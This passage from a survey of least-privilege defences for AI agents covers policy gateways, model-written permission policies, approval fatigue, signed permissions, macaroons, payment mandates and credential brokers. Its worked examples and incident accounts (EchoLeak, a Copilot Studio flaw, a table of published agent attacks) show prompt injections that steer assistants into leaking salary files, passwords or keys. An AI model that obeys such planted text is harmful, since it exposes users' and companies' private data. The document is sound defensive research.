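Studies of existing software find more ordinary failures of least privilege. *SkillScope* (2026) examined 68,312 published skills, which are packages that add abilities to an agent, and confirmed that 6,590 of them (9.6%) could take actions beyond what the user's task required. The detection tool isn't perfect, so the true share is uncertain. But these were real products, and many of them could have had narrower permissions without a difficult tradeoff between risks.

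### Limits written by an administrator

An administrator writes a policy before anyone makes a request, so an attacker's text can't influence it. But the policy has to suit every task that staff may reasonably ask for.

The policy in the gateway that Kodathala describes first checks whether the user's role may call the tool. It then checks whether file paths, web addresses, recipients and the size of any data written are within fixed limits, and finally how often the user's workspace has called the tool. A policy for one user overrides the workspace's policy, which overrides a cautious default. The agent cannot read or change any of these policies.

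In the AgentDojo banking test, where the standard attack already failed against both models, the main limit was a list of approved payees. The table shows what it cost:

| Model | Gateway | Attack success | Utility without an attack | Utility under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | No | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | Yes | 0% | 80% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | No | 0% | 100% | 60% |
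| Gemini 3 Flash | Yes | 0% | 80% | 40% |

Utility without an attack fell from 100% to 80% because the gateway blocked a legitimate first payment to a new payee. Since one payment caused the whole drop, the sample must have included only a few different user tasks, and the drop in daily use could be much larger or smaller. The gateway also blocked seven calls that would have helped the attacker, including two password changes, so the planted text had some effect on the models.

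Kodathala also tried up to eight other attack scenarios on 15 models, with five runs each, and all the models except Fable 5 made at least one dangerous call. The gateway blocked every dangerous call because the policy reserved those tools for the owner and the test treated the caller as someone else. That restriction wouldn't help Ana, whose assistant acts under her own identity. Kodathala acknowledges that only the limits on values and frequency apply when an attack uses the genuine user's authority.

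An administrator at Ana's company could approve a list of outside recipients, including the firm's accountant. The stranger wouldn't be on the list, so the assistant couldn't forward the salary file to them. It also couldn't reply to a new job applicant until someone added the applicant's address.

### Limits a model writes from the request

A model can read Ana's request and write a policy for that task alone. Separate policies could allow mail to Ben today and to the job applicant tomorrow without an administrator's help. But the model may leave out a permission the task needs, or may read hostile text and allow too much.

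Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, let a model write the policy but restrict how it can change the policy later. Their example is an agent whose user asks it to do whatever a colleague's email says:

1. The model writes a policy from the user's request. At first it allows only a search for that email.
2. The email asks for a summary of recent mail, posted to the user's account on Slack, a workplace messaging service. The model proposes adding the tools for this. Software compares the old and new policies and finds that the new one allows more, so someone has to approve it.
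3. The agent looks up the user's Slack name. The model proposes limiting messages to that name, and the software applies the change automatically because it only removes permissions.
4. One of the recent emails tells the agent to forward the whole inbox to an attacker. If this fools the model into proposing the email tool, the software again finds an expansion, and the approver can refuse it.

The comparison uses an *SMT solver*, a program that checks whether logical conditions can hold together. Here it can determine whether the new policy would allow any call that the old one blocked. If *P*ᵢ is the set of calls allowed at step *i*, then

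*P*ᵢ₊₁ ⊆ *P*ᵢ, unless someone approves an expansion

This addresses the GitLab problem, since planted text can't add permissions without approval. But the useful request in step 2 and the hostile one in step 4 both arrive in emails, and the solver can't determine which one the user would want. The protection disappears if the operator sets the system to approve every expansion automatically.

On AgentDojo, Shi and colleagues reduced attack success from 39.9% to 1.0% while keeping utility up, and only 6% of policy updates needed approval. The starting rate is much closer to GPT-4o's 47.7% in 2024 than to the zero that Kodathala measured for two 2026 models. So the result shows that these limits can protect an agent that often follows planted text, but not how much they would add to a model that already resists most of it.

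MiniScope, a 2025 system that Xu discusses, calculates the grant instead of letting a model write it freely. It works out which OAuth scopes contain others, assigns weights to them, finds the set with the lowest total weight that covers the agent's plan, and asks the user to approve it. According to Xu, the MiniScope paper doesn't discuss whether more than one set may tie for the lowest weight. For the BigQuery task, the weights would determine which of the two permissions the user saw, and the user might never learn about the other.

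Li, Cao and Xiao (2026), in *ToolFence*, try to make each permission more specific. A separate model reads only the user's request and reviewed descriptions of the tools, then writes limits for each action. Suppose a user asks the agent to pay $100 to the recipient named in a particular bill:

| Part of the permission | Limit |
|---|---|
| Tool | `send_money` |
| Amount | The $100 in the user's request |
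| Recipient | The name in the bill that the user specified |
| Stage | After the agent has read the bill |
| Number of uses | One |

Ordinary software checks these limits before each payment. If an attacker's email suggests a different recipient, the software blocks the payment because that name isn't in the bill. It also blocks a second payment to the correct recipient. When a task needs something the original policy left out, another model reviews the proposed action and can approve a new permission.

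With Qwen3-max as the agent, *ToolFence* reduced attack success on AgentDojo from 21.2% to 0%, while utility without an attack fell only from 66.3% to 64.3%. In a timed sample, average task time rose from 6.3 to 10.3 seconds.

In a test with Llama 3.3 70B on another benchmark, ASB, attacks succeeded 5.1% of the time against the full system and 24.0% of the time without the checks on values such as recipients. Removing the option to approve missing permissions hardly affected security, but it reduced utility under attack from 44.3% to 35.8%, below the undefended agent's 40.1%. A policy that can't be expanded may therefore hinder legitimate work more than having no policy.

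Slower and more elaborate attacks still often worked. In a benchmark where attackers spread their instructions over many records, attacks succeeded 20.1% to 38.3% of the time across the three models tested. Li, Cao and Xiao found that such instructions could make a harmful action look necessary, and the reviewing model sometimes granted too much permission. Checking where a value came from also fails if the user supplies the wrong one. In one banking task, the user's request gave the attacker's account as the new landlord's.

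### Allowlists, argument limits and ordering rules

A policy written for one task can limit which tools the agent uses, which values it sends and the order of its actions. Shavit (2026), in *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation*, compares these rules. For each AgentDojo task, a model reads the request and the list of tools, but no tool outputs, and writes a plan. Software then applies up to three kinds of rule:

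- An *allowlist* permits only the tools in the plan.
- *Argument limits* restrict values that the request determines, such as a named recipient.
- *Ordering rules* block a tool until the agent has completed the steps that have to come first.

Calls that break the allowlist or the ordering rules are blocked. Calls with the wrong values are flagged for review. The table gives the results for 76 tasks that Shavit did not use to develop the method:

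| Rules | Attack success | Legitimate tasks with any call blocked or flagged | Legitimate tasks with a call blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.7% | None | None |
| Allowlist | 10.2% | 16.2% | 16.2% |
| Allowlist and argument limits | 5.5% | 32.9% | 16.2% |
| Allowlist and ordering rules | 8.1% | 28.5% | 28.5% |
| Full system | 3.3% | 40.4% | 31.1% |

The allowlist provides most of the protection. Argument limits cut the remaining attack success roughly in half without blocking more legitimate tasks, although someone has to review the extra flagged calls. Adding ordering rules to the allowlist and argument limits reduces attack success by only 2.2 percentage points and nearly doubles the share of tasks with a blocked call. An agent may have a good reason to work in a different order from the one the model planned.

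Much of the remaining disruption to legitimate tasks comes from incomplete plans. Plans included an average of 4.1 of the 11 to 28 available tools, and about 15% of legitimate tasks needed a tool the plan had left out. Shavit therefore tried letting the agent freely look up the user's own data, such as mail and calendar entries, while still checking anything that changed data or sent it elsewhere. With an allowlist and argument limits, this reduced the share of tasks with a blocked call from 16.2% to 8.8%. The attack success rate at the harmful step, such as sending the data, stayed at 4.3%.

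Page visits could not have the same exemption, because an agent can leak private data by putting it in the address of a page it visits. When Shavit exempted page visits in the full system, the attack success rate at the harmful step rose from 2.0% to 5.8%.

An important weakness of the comparison is that Shavit applied the rules afterwards to recorded runs of a May 2024 version of GPT-4o, rather than running the agents with the rules in place. After a blocked call, a real agent might have found another way to complete the attack or the user's task. In a small live test with the newer GPT-5.2, attacks failed in all 20 runs without any defence, so Shavit didn't test the rules on that model.

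A simpler method, AgentDojo's tool filter, also did well. It uses a model to choose the relevant tools before the agent starts. In live runs on the same 76 tasks with the same GPT-4o version, it reduced attack success to 6.5% without reducing utility. A company with limited time could reasonably start with a short tool list for each task, then add limits on recipients and accounts. The evidence for ordering rules is weaker. Li, Cao and Xiao found that limiting the stage at which a tool could be used, and how many times, blocked many unauthorized calls, but they had added calls designed to break exactly those limits.

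These trade-offs are easy to miss if a test reports only how many attacks failed. Surapani and colleagues recommend also measuring wrongly blocked actions, delay, the burden on users, whether the system works with a company's existing identity software, and whether it keeps a usable record.

### User approval is also a permission

When Ana clicks "allow", she adds to the assistant's permissions. If she clicks "always allow", the new permission also covers later requests, including ones that a stranger's text may cause. Her approval is a useful safeguard only if she understands what it permits and considers it before clicking.

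*How researchers are teaching AI agents to ask for permission*, a December 2025 press report from Help Net Security, describes a study in which people decided what a simulated assistant could share. About 95% allowed automatic sharing at least once, and about 90% shared unnecessary information in at least some situations. The article doesn't name the study or its authors, so the methods are difficult to check. Still, the results suggest that people are somewhat selective. When the assistant asked for data that didn't fit the task, the share choosing "always" fell from about 83% to 74%. Participants also withheld Social Security numbers almost half the time, even for tasks that might require them.

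Coding agents may ask for approval dozens of times a day. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users of its coding agent accepted 93% of permission prompts. By August, the figure was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most of the commands may have been safe, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless. Users rejected 39% of the plans the agent presented, so they seem to examine some requests more closely.

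Anthropic also reports a more direct test of attention. A research company hired 1,053 people for a coding study and replaced one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 people (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This decline is called *approval fatigue*. The participants were working in a test environment and might have been more careful with their own files.

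Users also give permissions that are much broader than they look. By June 2026, about half of active command-line users had created a rule that let some commands run without an approval prompt. Many of these rules allowed any Python program to run. Such a program can delete files or send them to another computer, so a rule that looks like permission for one tool allows nearly everything the user can do. In a quarter of interactive sessions, users had turned approval prompts off from the start.

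Anthropic's alternative, auto mode, uses another model to review the agent's actions. The reviewer receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed calls, but not the agent's explanations or the tool outputs, so text planted in a web page can't reach it directly. In the experiment, it blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands (89%), including 800 that the human participants had approved. The participants blocked only six that it had allowed, so requiring approval from both would have stopped 943.

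These are a company's figures in support of its own product, and an earlier test was less favourable. In that test, the reviewing model missed 17% of 52 real cases where the agent had gone beyond its instructions. With so few cases, the true rate could be from about 9% to 30%. Anthropic found that the model usually identified the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had agreed to it. For example, a request to tidy up a proposed code change doesn't give permission to overwrite the project's history. Anthropic still recommends that people personally review important changes to live systems.

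The number of prompts matters too. A system like *Progent*, which requests approval only to expand permissions, leaves a person with far fewer decisions than one that requests it for every action. Each prompt should also describe what is about to happen. "Send salaries.xlsx to an address outside the company?" gives Ana a better chance of noticing the stranger's attack than "Allow the assistant to send mail?"

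Some actions can be blocked with no option to approve them. In auto mode, the reviewer is designed never to approve certain actions, including sending secrets outside the user's own systems. Companies can add their own rules, so Ana's employer could apply a similar one to the salary file. Then the assistant couldn't send the file to the stranger even if Ana clicked "allow" at the end of a long day. She would have to send the figures herself when the firm's accountant needed them.

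## Signed permissions and hidden credentials

The limits someone sets for a task have to reach the software that enforces them. This is simple when Ana's employer both keeps the policy and checks the calls. It is harder when Ana approves something on her phone and another company's server has to act on it, because her approval may pass through an assistant that a stranger has steered. A digital signature lets the server detect any change to the approval. An API key can't be protected this way, since anyone who reads it can use it, so it has to be kept where the assistant can't access it.

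### Permissions attached to a prompt

Chan (2025), in *Encrypted Prompt*, proposes that the user's device attach a statement of current permissions to every prompt:

1. The device works out what the user may do right now. It can consider which account is logged in, where the device is, and whether the user has entered a password or fingerprint in the last five minutes.
2. It appends a short block to the prompt. The block has a marker at each end, with the permissions and a public key in between.
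3. The server finds the block before the model processes the prompt. It looks up the private key that belongs to those permissions and checks that the two keys match.
4. The model reads the prompt and produces tool calls.
5. The server compares each call with the permissions. It runs the calls they cover, and for any other call it refuses or asks the user for further proof of identity.

Permissions can be a single number, with level 1 for reading and level 2 for changing things. They can also be a yes or no for each tool, or a graph of which tools may be used after which others.

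In one of Chan's examples, a user asks for a chicken sandwich recipe from a cooking website. The permission level is low but allows web page fetches, so the server fetches the page. The page contains an instruction to email the user's password to an attacker. Chan assumes the model follows it and calls the email tool. Sending email requires a higher permission level, so the server refuses the call and notifies the user.

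The paper relies on three such examples and reports no experiments or measurements. No experiment is needed to show that a forbidden call can't run if the server's check works. But nobody has measured how often the check would interrupt legitimate work. Chan expects no excessive refusals because developers set the permissions in advance, yet Kodathala's preset list of payees blocked a legitimate first payment.

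The most useful idea may be to check information from the device. In one example, someone asks the assistant to email a stored password, and the server refuses because nobody has entered the phone's password in the last five minutes. A policy based only on the account's role could have allowed the request.

Chan acknowledges that the method can't stop a harmful call that the permissions allow. If Ana asks only for a summary of her mail, her device can attach a read-only permission, and the server will refuse to forward the salary file. If she also asks the assistant to send Ben the travel policy, the permissions must include sending mail, and the stranger's request can go through.

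### What a signature has to cover

The server needs to verify that nobody has changed the permissions, and encryption alone isn't enough for that. If the device encrypted them with the server's public key, for example, an attacker could use the same key to encrypt a higher permission level. Despite the method's name, the permissions don't need to be secret, because an attacker gains little from learning that Ana may read mail but not send it.

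Chan's check has a similar gap. As the paper describes it, the server picks a private key based on the permissions it received and compares it with the public key sent with them. An attacker who can alter the request could replace "level 1" and its public key with "level 3" and its public key, and the keys would still match. The paper suggests several algorithms, including some for signatures, but doesn't describe signing the permissions.

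To close the gap, the device can sign a record of the permissions. If *m* is the record, the device computes

*s* = Sign(private key, *m*)

and the server accepts the record only if Verify(public key, *m*, *s*) succeeds.

The signature protects only what is in the record. Suppose Ana gives her fingerprint at 9:00 so that the assistant can send a contract, and her phone signs a permission to send mail. If the record contains only her name and the permission, someone who copies it from a log can attach it to a different prompt next week. The signature will still be valid. Software can make the same mistake without an attacker, for example by saving the permission and attaching it to Ana's next request. A safer record has more fields:

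| Field in the signed record | What it prevents |
|---|---|
| Permissions | Raising the level |
| User | Using Ana's permission in Ben's session |
| Hash of the prompt | Attaching the permission to a different request |
| Name of the server | Presenting the permission to another service |
| Expiry time | Using the permission next week |
| One-time number | Submitting the same request twice |

The server has to remember each one-time number until the record expires, or it won't recognise a repeat. The record is also reliable only if Ana's phone is secure, because malicious software might get the phone to sign permissions she never approved.

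The hash covers only the prompt Ana typed, not the stranger's email, which the assistant reads later while carrying out the same request.

### Tokens that a holder can only narrow

A signed record works well between one device and one server, but rights also need to be reduced as they pass from one agent to the next. With OAuth token exchange, each handover requires a request to the authorization server. A *macaroon* is a token whose permissions its holder can reduce without contacting anyone. *AIP* (2026), a proposal for agent identity, traces the idea to a 2014 paper by Birgisson and colleagues.

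A macaroon contains an identifier, a list of restrictions and a tag. The tag is a keyed code like the one in Kodathala's gateway. The document store starts with a secret key *k* and the identifier *n*, and computes the first tag with a keyed hash *H*:

*t*₀ = *H*(*k*, *n*)

To add restriction *c*ᵢ, the holder uses the current tag as the key for the next one and then discards the old tag:

*t*ᵢ = *H*(*t*ᵢ₋₁, *c*ᵢ)

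Anyone with *t*₁ can compute *t*₂, but nobody can feasibly work backwards from *t*₂ to *t*₁. Suppose Ana wants the travel policy, and her assistant uses a sub-agent to find it:

| Handover | Restriction added | Tag passed on | What the token now allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document store to Ana | User is Ana | *t*₁ | Anything Ana may do with her files |
| Ana to the assistant | Read only, company-policy folder, until 10:15 | *t*₂ | Reading company policies |
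| Assistant to the sub-agent | Only `travel-policy.pdf`, until 10:05 | *t*₃ | Reading one file |

When the sub-agent requests the file, the document store recomputes the tags from *k*, compares the last one with *t*₃, and checks that every restriction holds. If planted text leads the sub-agent to delete the third restriction, the request needs *t*₂, which the sub-agent never received. If the sub-agent adds "payroll folder" instead, the token becomes useless because no file can satisfy all the restrictions.

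The runtime should add the restrictions, since a steered model could pass on a token without narrowing it. The sub-agent also must not have a broader token of its own, or it could leak data the way the reporting agent leaked salaries through its service account.

Someone still has to decide which restrictions to add. *CAPMAS* (2026) describes a system of agents that narrow macaroons when passing them on. It argues that no finite list of privileges can capture every request in ordinary language. It treats choosing restrictions as a search problem, partly because language models are slow and costly at choosing from a large set of permissions.

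Ordinary macaroons also work best within one organisation. A service needs the secret key to check a tag on its own, and anyone with that key can create new tokens. *AIP* therefore describes macaroons as suitable for simple cases in which everyone who checks them is trusted. Later proposals use public-key signatures. In *Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents* (2026), each token is a signed record that identifies the agent, the signer and the resource, and includes limits such as a budget or a ban on further delegation. The signer can be the user or an agent authorised by an earlier token.

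Ana would sign a grant for the assistant, and the assistant's runtime would sign a smaller one for the sub-agent. The document store would check both signatures and check that the second grant allows nothing beyond the first. It would need only public keys, and its log could record who delegated to whom. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) argues for keeping the chain of delegation visible, so that a policy can depend on how authority reached an agent as well as how much is left.

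Such tokens are hard to cancel when agents can narrow and pass them on without contacting a central server, because no server then has a complete list. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) describes cancellation without central contact as an open research problem. The usual precaution is a short expiry. Anyone who copies an ordinary macaroon can also use it, so a thief with the sub-agent's token could read the travel policy until 10:05, but not the salary file.

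### Signed mandates for purchases

Payment companies want similar proof of what a customer has allowed an agent to buy. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) uses signed permissions called *mandates*. Help Net Security's *FIDO Alliance wants to keep AI agents from going rogue* (2026) reports that Google has given the protocol to the FIDO Alliance, an industry group known for its work on passkeys, and that members from Mastercard and Visa chair the group's payments working group.

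The current specification, AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, has two types of mandate. A *Checkout Mandate* shows the merchant what the agent may buy, and a *Payment Mandate* shows the payment companies what the agent may pay. Each type can be *open*, setting conditions for a future purchase, or *closed*, covering one particular order. Descriptions of earlier versions use other names, such as Intent Mandate and Cart Mandate.

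AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* includes an example with limited-edition gold sneakers. If Ana wanted her agent to buy them while she was away, the process would be:

1. The agent drafts the conditions, which are one pair, this model and size, and one named merchant.
2. An approval screen shows Ana the conditions. The specification calls this a *trusted surface* and forbids using a language model for it. Once she approves, software creates signed open mandates that include the agent's public key. In the example, the open Checkout Mandate expires after an hour.
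3. The merchant prepares and signs an order for one pair at $199.
4. The agent signs closed mandates for this order with its own private key. They contain a hash of the order, so they don't fit any other. The example also names the merchant as the recipient and includes a one-time number.
5. The merchant checks the order against Ana's conditions. The company that supplies her card details checks the Payment Mandate before releasing a payment credential. If either finds a condition it doesn't recognise, the check fails.
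6. The agent receives signed receipts for the order and the payment.

If Ana is present, she approves the final order herself and doesn't need an open mandate. In both cases, ordinary code does the checking, even if the merchant also uses a model.

AP2's *Security and Privacy Considerations* assumes that developers can't prevent prompt injection and tells them to treat every agent as a potential attacker. Suppose a prompt injection on a product page makes Ana's agent order a $900 watch. An honest merchant will reject the order because the watch isn't in the Checkout Mandate. A dishonest merchant might skip that check, but the card company can still refuse the payment if Ana's Payment Mandate limits the price or the recipient.

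Under AP2, an agent that has presented an open mandate must not present another unless it receives a rejection. This rule is meant to keep the agent from approving several orders with the same permission. The agent must also reduce what the open mandate allows after a successful purchase. A steered agent may not follow either rule, so the companies checking payments need their own record of earlier uses. AP2 already requires such tracking for repeat purchases, where a mandate can limit the frequency and number of payments. It doesn't yet support splitting one open Checkout Mandate across several orders, partly because of the risk of duplicates.

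A mandate's protection also depends on its conditions. The agent drafts them, and if Ana approves them without reading, a valid signature may cover something she didn't want. Some requests are also hard to write as conditions. In one of AP2's examples, a user asks for two concert tickets close to the stage for under $1,000. Software can easily check the price but not whether the seats are close enough, so the merchant can require the user to return and confirm.

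American Express has a similar problem with its plan to cover mistakes by registered agents. According to ABC Money's *Amex sets out how AI shopping agents should prove what customers asked* (2026), claims may fail when the customer asked for something subjective, such as the "best" product. The system for recording what customers want had no live integrations when American Express published the design in October.

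Mastercard and Google developed Verifiable Intent, a standard compatible with AP2. The Paypers' *Mastercard, Antom test AI agent payments* reports that an agent used it to buy a cup of coffee in a live transaction. AP2 is still unfinished. Its current version doesn't cover one shopping agent delegating to another, so it can't yet handle a chain like Ana's. Before version 0.2, *Whispers of Wealth* (2026) reported prompt-injection weaknesses in a prototype built with AP2. Developers using the protocol might introduce such weaknesses by accident.

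AP2's *Agent Authorization* suggests that the same approach could work outside payments. Ana might sign a mandate to send `travel-policy.pdf` once to Ben before 10:15. If the mail service accepted mail from the assistant only with a mandate, it could then refuse to send the salary file to the stranger. A mandate would be less practical for "answer this morning's mail", because Ana doesn't yet know what the replies will contain.

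### Credential brokers

Ana's runtime attaches the mail token, so the model never receives it. Coding agents often have more access, because they can run commands on a computer where a key may be stored in a file or in the program's settings. According to course slides from UT Austin, every permitted tool call can reach such a key, including calls caused by malicious instructions.

A *credential broker* is software outside the agent that holds the real keys and adds them to approved requests. Infisical, which sells one, explains how it handles a request to GitHub, a service that stores programmers' code:

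1. The agent sends its request with a placeholder where the GitHub token should be.
2. The request goes to the broker first. The agent's computer trusts a certificate from the broker, which lets the broker decrypt the request.
3. The broker authenticates the agent and checks the destination against its rules.
4. It replaces the placeholder with the real token and sends the request to GitHub over a new encrypted connection.
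5. GitHub's reply returns to the agent through the broker.

OpenClaw, a system for running agents, has a similar feature that is off by default. A user can store an OpenAI key and approve only OpenAI's API address for it. The agent can call OpenAI with the placeholder, but the broker refuses requests to any other address. The error message includes the command for approving the new address, so the user should make sure the agent can't run that command.

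Some designs give the agent a real credential that expires quickly. agentgateway (2026) argues that this gives a thief less time to use the credential but still leaves a reusable secret in the agent's memory. It prefers to add the credential only as a request leaves. Hartman (2026) proposes a broker that keeps real credentials away from agents and issues them short-lived substitutes with narrow permissions. The proposal is an individual draft for an internet standard, and the March version expired on 30 September.

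Instructions to the agent are a weaker alternative. AWS's *Use secrets safely with AI Coding Agents* describes an add-on that teaches coding agents to use references to secrets instead of reading the secret values. AWS calls it "a best-effort defense, not a security boundary" and recommends combining it with limits on the agent's permissions.

### Stealing a key and misusing it

A broker prevents theft only if the credential has no other way to reach the agent. In a demonstration in Infisical's *How Agent Vault Works*, an agent sent a placeholder to Postman Echo, a service that repeats whatever it receives. The reply contained the real credential, which shows that the broker had inserted it and that an approved destination can return it to the agent. To prevent this, dvergr, a small open-source project, removes the credential from replies. That helps when the service repeats the credential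 exactly, but a simple filter could miss an encoded copy. Owners should avoid approving destinations that repeat credentials.

OpenClaw warns that an agent can still read an old copy of a key left unencrypted in an accessible file. If the agent can also connect to the internet directly, it can use that key without the broker. DataRobot's *Credentials should never reach the model* recommends blocking every direct route for calls that carry credentials. The broker then becomes an attractive target because it holds all the keys and can read the traffic.

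Even a perfect broker does not prevent misuse of the key through approved requests:

| What the steered agent tries | Agent holds the real key | Broker holds the key |
|---|---|---|
| Print the key in its answer | Key leaks | Only the placeholder leaks |
| Send the key to the attacker's website | Key leaks | Broker refuses, or only the placeholder leaks |
| Let the attacker use the key from another computer | Works until someone cancels the key | Fails, because the attacker never gets the key |
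| Send a harmful request to an approved service | Works | Works unless another rule blocks it |

The last row describes the stranger's attack on Ana. If her assistant used a broker, the broker would receive a request to email the salary file, find that the mail service is an approved destination, and add the real token. The stranger would get the file without ever seeing the token. The broker would still limit the damage, because the stranger would have no token to use later to read the rest of her mail.

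Approving only a few destinations doesn't solve this, because the attacker may also use one of the approved services. A coding agent with access to GitHub could copy private code into the attacker's public project, and the request would go to the approved address with a valid token. The broker can read each request, so it can check the values inside it. For GitHub, the owner could list the projects the agent may write to instead of approving the whole site.

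## Misuse within granted permissions

A credential broker can keep Ana's mail token secret and still let the stranger's request through, even when every component follows its rules. Engineers knew about this kind of failure long before language models and have a good remedy for it in ordinary software, but that remedy works less well when the intermediary is a model that reads mail sent by other people.

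### The compiler that overwrote the bills

The term "confused deputy" comes from Hardy's 1988 paper *The Confused Deputy*, which describes an accident at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Customers there used a compiler, a program that turns source code into something the computer can run, and could name a file for its debugging output. The compiler also kept statistics in a file in its own directory, SYSX, so the staff had given it permission to write to any file in that directory. The company's billing records were in SYSX too.

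1. A customer ran the compiler and named the billing file as the place for debugging output.
2. The compiler asked the operating system to open a file with that name for writing.
3. The operating system found that the compiler had a licence for SYSX and allowed the request.
4. The compiler wrote its output over the billing records, and the company lost them.

The customer had no right to change the billing file, but the compiler did, which made it a confused deputy. Hardy explains that the compiler had authority from both its licence and the customer who ran it. It needed the licence only for the statistics, but it could not specify which authority the operating system should use for each request.

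The obvious repairs didn't work well. Tymshare couldn't stop the compiler from writing to other directories, because customers had good reasons to send output there. It couldn't block output to every file in SYSX, because someone with proper access might want output there. A list of sensitive files would have needed updating whenever staff added a sensitive file. Tymshare added a way for a program to choose between its two authorities, but some programs soon needed more than two. Hardy recalls that each new permission made some safe program unsafe, and each new restriction broke a legitimate one.

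He preferred *capabilities*, which are references that both identify an object and carry permission to use it. The compiler would hold one for the statistics file, and the customer would supply another for the debugging output. A customer who isn't allowed to write to the billing file has no capability for that file to give the compiler, and typing the file's name wouldn't send the output there.

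### From the compiler to Ana's assistant

In Ana's case, the stranger's email supplies the words "salary file" and an address, and Ana's token authorizes the access. Capabilities would help if the assistant held one only for the travel policy. But if Ana has also asked it to check this month's pay, it holds one for the salary file too. The stranger then doesn't need to supply a capability, because the email only has to get the model to use the one Ana provided.

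At Tymshare, a programmer could have specified once, in code, which capability was for statistics and which was for debugging output. The assistant's developers can't do the same, because the model selects which capability to use for which purpose at every step, based on a sequence of tokens that includes the stranger's email. David C's phrase "inherently confusable deputy" reflects this difference, since he accepts that developers can fix a classical confused deputy.

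The problem doesn't depend on mail or salaries. It follows from three premises:

1. An agent must hold some permissions to be useful.
2. A permission check sees who is calling, which operation they want and with what values. It doesn't see whose wish caused the call.
3. Text written by other people can cause the agent to make a call.

It follows that some calls can pass every check although nobody entitled to direct the agent wanted them. If *i* is the identity, *o* the operation and *a* the values in the call, the check computes

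*C*(*i*, *o*, *a*) = allow or block

and must give the same answer whenever these three are the same.

A rule about recipients can stop the stranger's original request, because the stranger's address is one of the values in *a*. But suppose the company has approved its outside accountant to receive the salary file, which Ana sends every December. In March, someone breaks into the accountant's mailbox and sends Ana an email with planted text asking for the file to be sent to the usual address. The assistant's call is identical to the one Ana wants in December, so the rule allows it.

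| Check | Salary file to the stranger | Salary file to the accountant in March |
|---|---|---|
| Ana's identity and token | Passes | Passes |
| Scope for sending mail | Passes | Passes |
| Ana's right to open the file | Passes | Passes |
| Credential broker | Passes | Passes |
| List of approved outside recipients | Blocked | Passes |

If the company added the month to the rule, the attacker could wait until December. Narrow grants still help, because each limit reduces the number of harmful calls that can pass. But some harmful calls will still pass after the company has added every limit of this kind that it can, as Chan also accepts for permissions attached to a prompt.

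### What failed in real products

In June 2025, Aim Security disclosed EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, which answers questions using a company's mail and documents. An outsider's email could cause Copilot to send private data to an outside server without the user clicking on anything. Copilot had permission to read both the email and the private data, but another control failed to keep the email's text from influencing what happened to the data. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers.

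CVE-2026-21520 is a publicly catalogued flaw in Copilot Studio, Microsoft's product for building company agents. Capsule Security found that text an outsider typed into a form could lead an agent to email out customer data. The agent had permission to read the data and send mail, and again nothing reliably separated the outsider's text from the agent's instructions.

Christodorescu and colleagues describe 11 published attacks on agents and name the security principles each one violated. These include least privilege and *complete mediation*, which means that every access is checked. *Tamper resistance* means that an attacker can't alter the parts of the system that enforce security. *Secure information flow* means that private data doesn't reach people who shouldn't have it, and that text of unknown origin doesn't control sensitive actions. By the paper's account of each case, all 11 attacks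 violated secure information flow, so the table lists only the other principles.

| Product or attack | Other principles violated | Control that was missing or too weak |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft 365 Copilot | Least privilege, complete mediation | Approval before using sensitive data |
| Devin (exposed files) | Least privilege | Limits on what a testing tool could make public |
| ChatGPT memories | Tamper resistance | Review of text before saving it as a memory |
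| Amp | Tamper resistance | Protection of the agent's settings from the agent |
| DeepSeek | Complete mediation | Separation of uploaded text from web code |
| Terminal DiLLMa (command-line tools) | Complete mediation | Filtering of the model's output |
| ChatGPT Operator | None | A check on where each request came from |
| Devin (leaked secrets) | Least privilege | Limits on secret files and outside servers |
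| Cursor | Least privilege, complete mediation, tamper resistance | Limits on which files the agent could read |
| Claude Code | Least privilege | Limits on a command that needed no approval |
| AI ClickFix (agents that operate a computer) | Least privilege, reliance on someone not being tricked | A barrier between web pages and the command line |

The Copilot case in the table is older than EchoLeak and required the user to click a link.

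Narrower permissions would have helped in the six cases that violated least privilege, but the paper doesn't attribute the other five to overly broad permissions. These proportions are weak evidence about attacks in general, because Christodorescu and colleagues chose the cases to illustrate different principles. Some of the failures were also ordinary oversights. Claude Code's developers required approval for many commands that can send data elsewhere, but missed one. A better list would have stopped that attack without the system having to know who wanted the command run.

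### Splitting up the permissions

An agent needs permissions to be useful, but it may not need all of them together. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, names three abilities that let an attacker steal data when one agent has them all:

- access to private data
- exposure to untrusted content
- a way to communicate with the outside

The attacker needs untrusted content to give the model instructions, private data to steal, and a way to get that data out. If any one of these is missing, the theft fails.

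Ana's assistant can read private data, is exposed to strangers' text, and can send data out. Her mailbox alone accounts for the first two. Willison's example of a single tool with all three is GitHub's MCP server, which could read public reports that anyone can write, open private projects, and publish proposed changes. Some ways of sending data out are easy to overlook. An assistant without `send_mail` can still pass data to an attacker by loading an image from a web address that contains the data, or by showing Ana a link to click. Willison notes that vendors usually fixed such flaws quickly by blocking the way out, but people who combine tools from different sources have no vendor to do this.

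Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns a similar list into a design rule. In one session, an agent may have at most two of these properties:

- **A:** it processes untrustworthy inputs.
- **B:** it can access sensitive systems or private data.
- **C:** it can change something or communicate externally.

Property C is broader than Willison's third item because it includes sabotage, such as deleting appointments. A new session starts with a fresh input, so text from the previous session can't influence it. If a task needs all three properties in one session, Meta requires supervision, usually by a person who approves the agent's actions.

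Meta works through an email assistant much like Ana's. Applied to her, the three permitted combinations look like this:

| Kept | What changes | What Ana loses | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| B and C | The assistant reads mail only from trusted senders | Help with customers, suppliers and job applicants | Ben forwards a stranger's email with planted text in it |
| A and C | The assistant can't reach her mailbox or company files | Nearly everything she uses it for | It sends unwanted messages or gives false answers |
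| A and B | It sends mail only to trusted recipients, or after she approves the draft | Automatic replies to anyone new | She approves a bad draft, or a trusted recipient asks for the wrong file |

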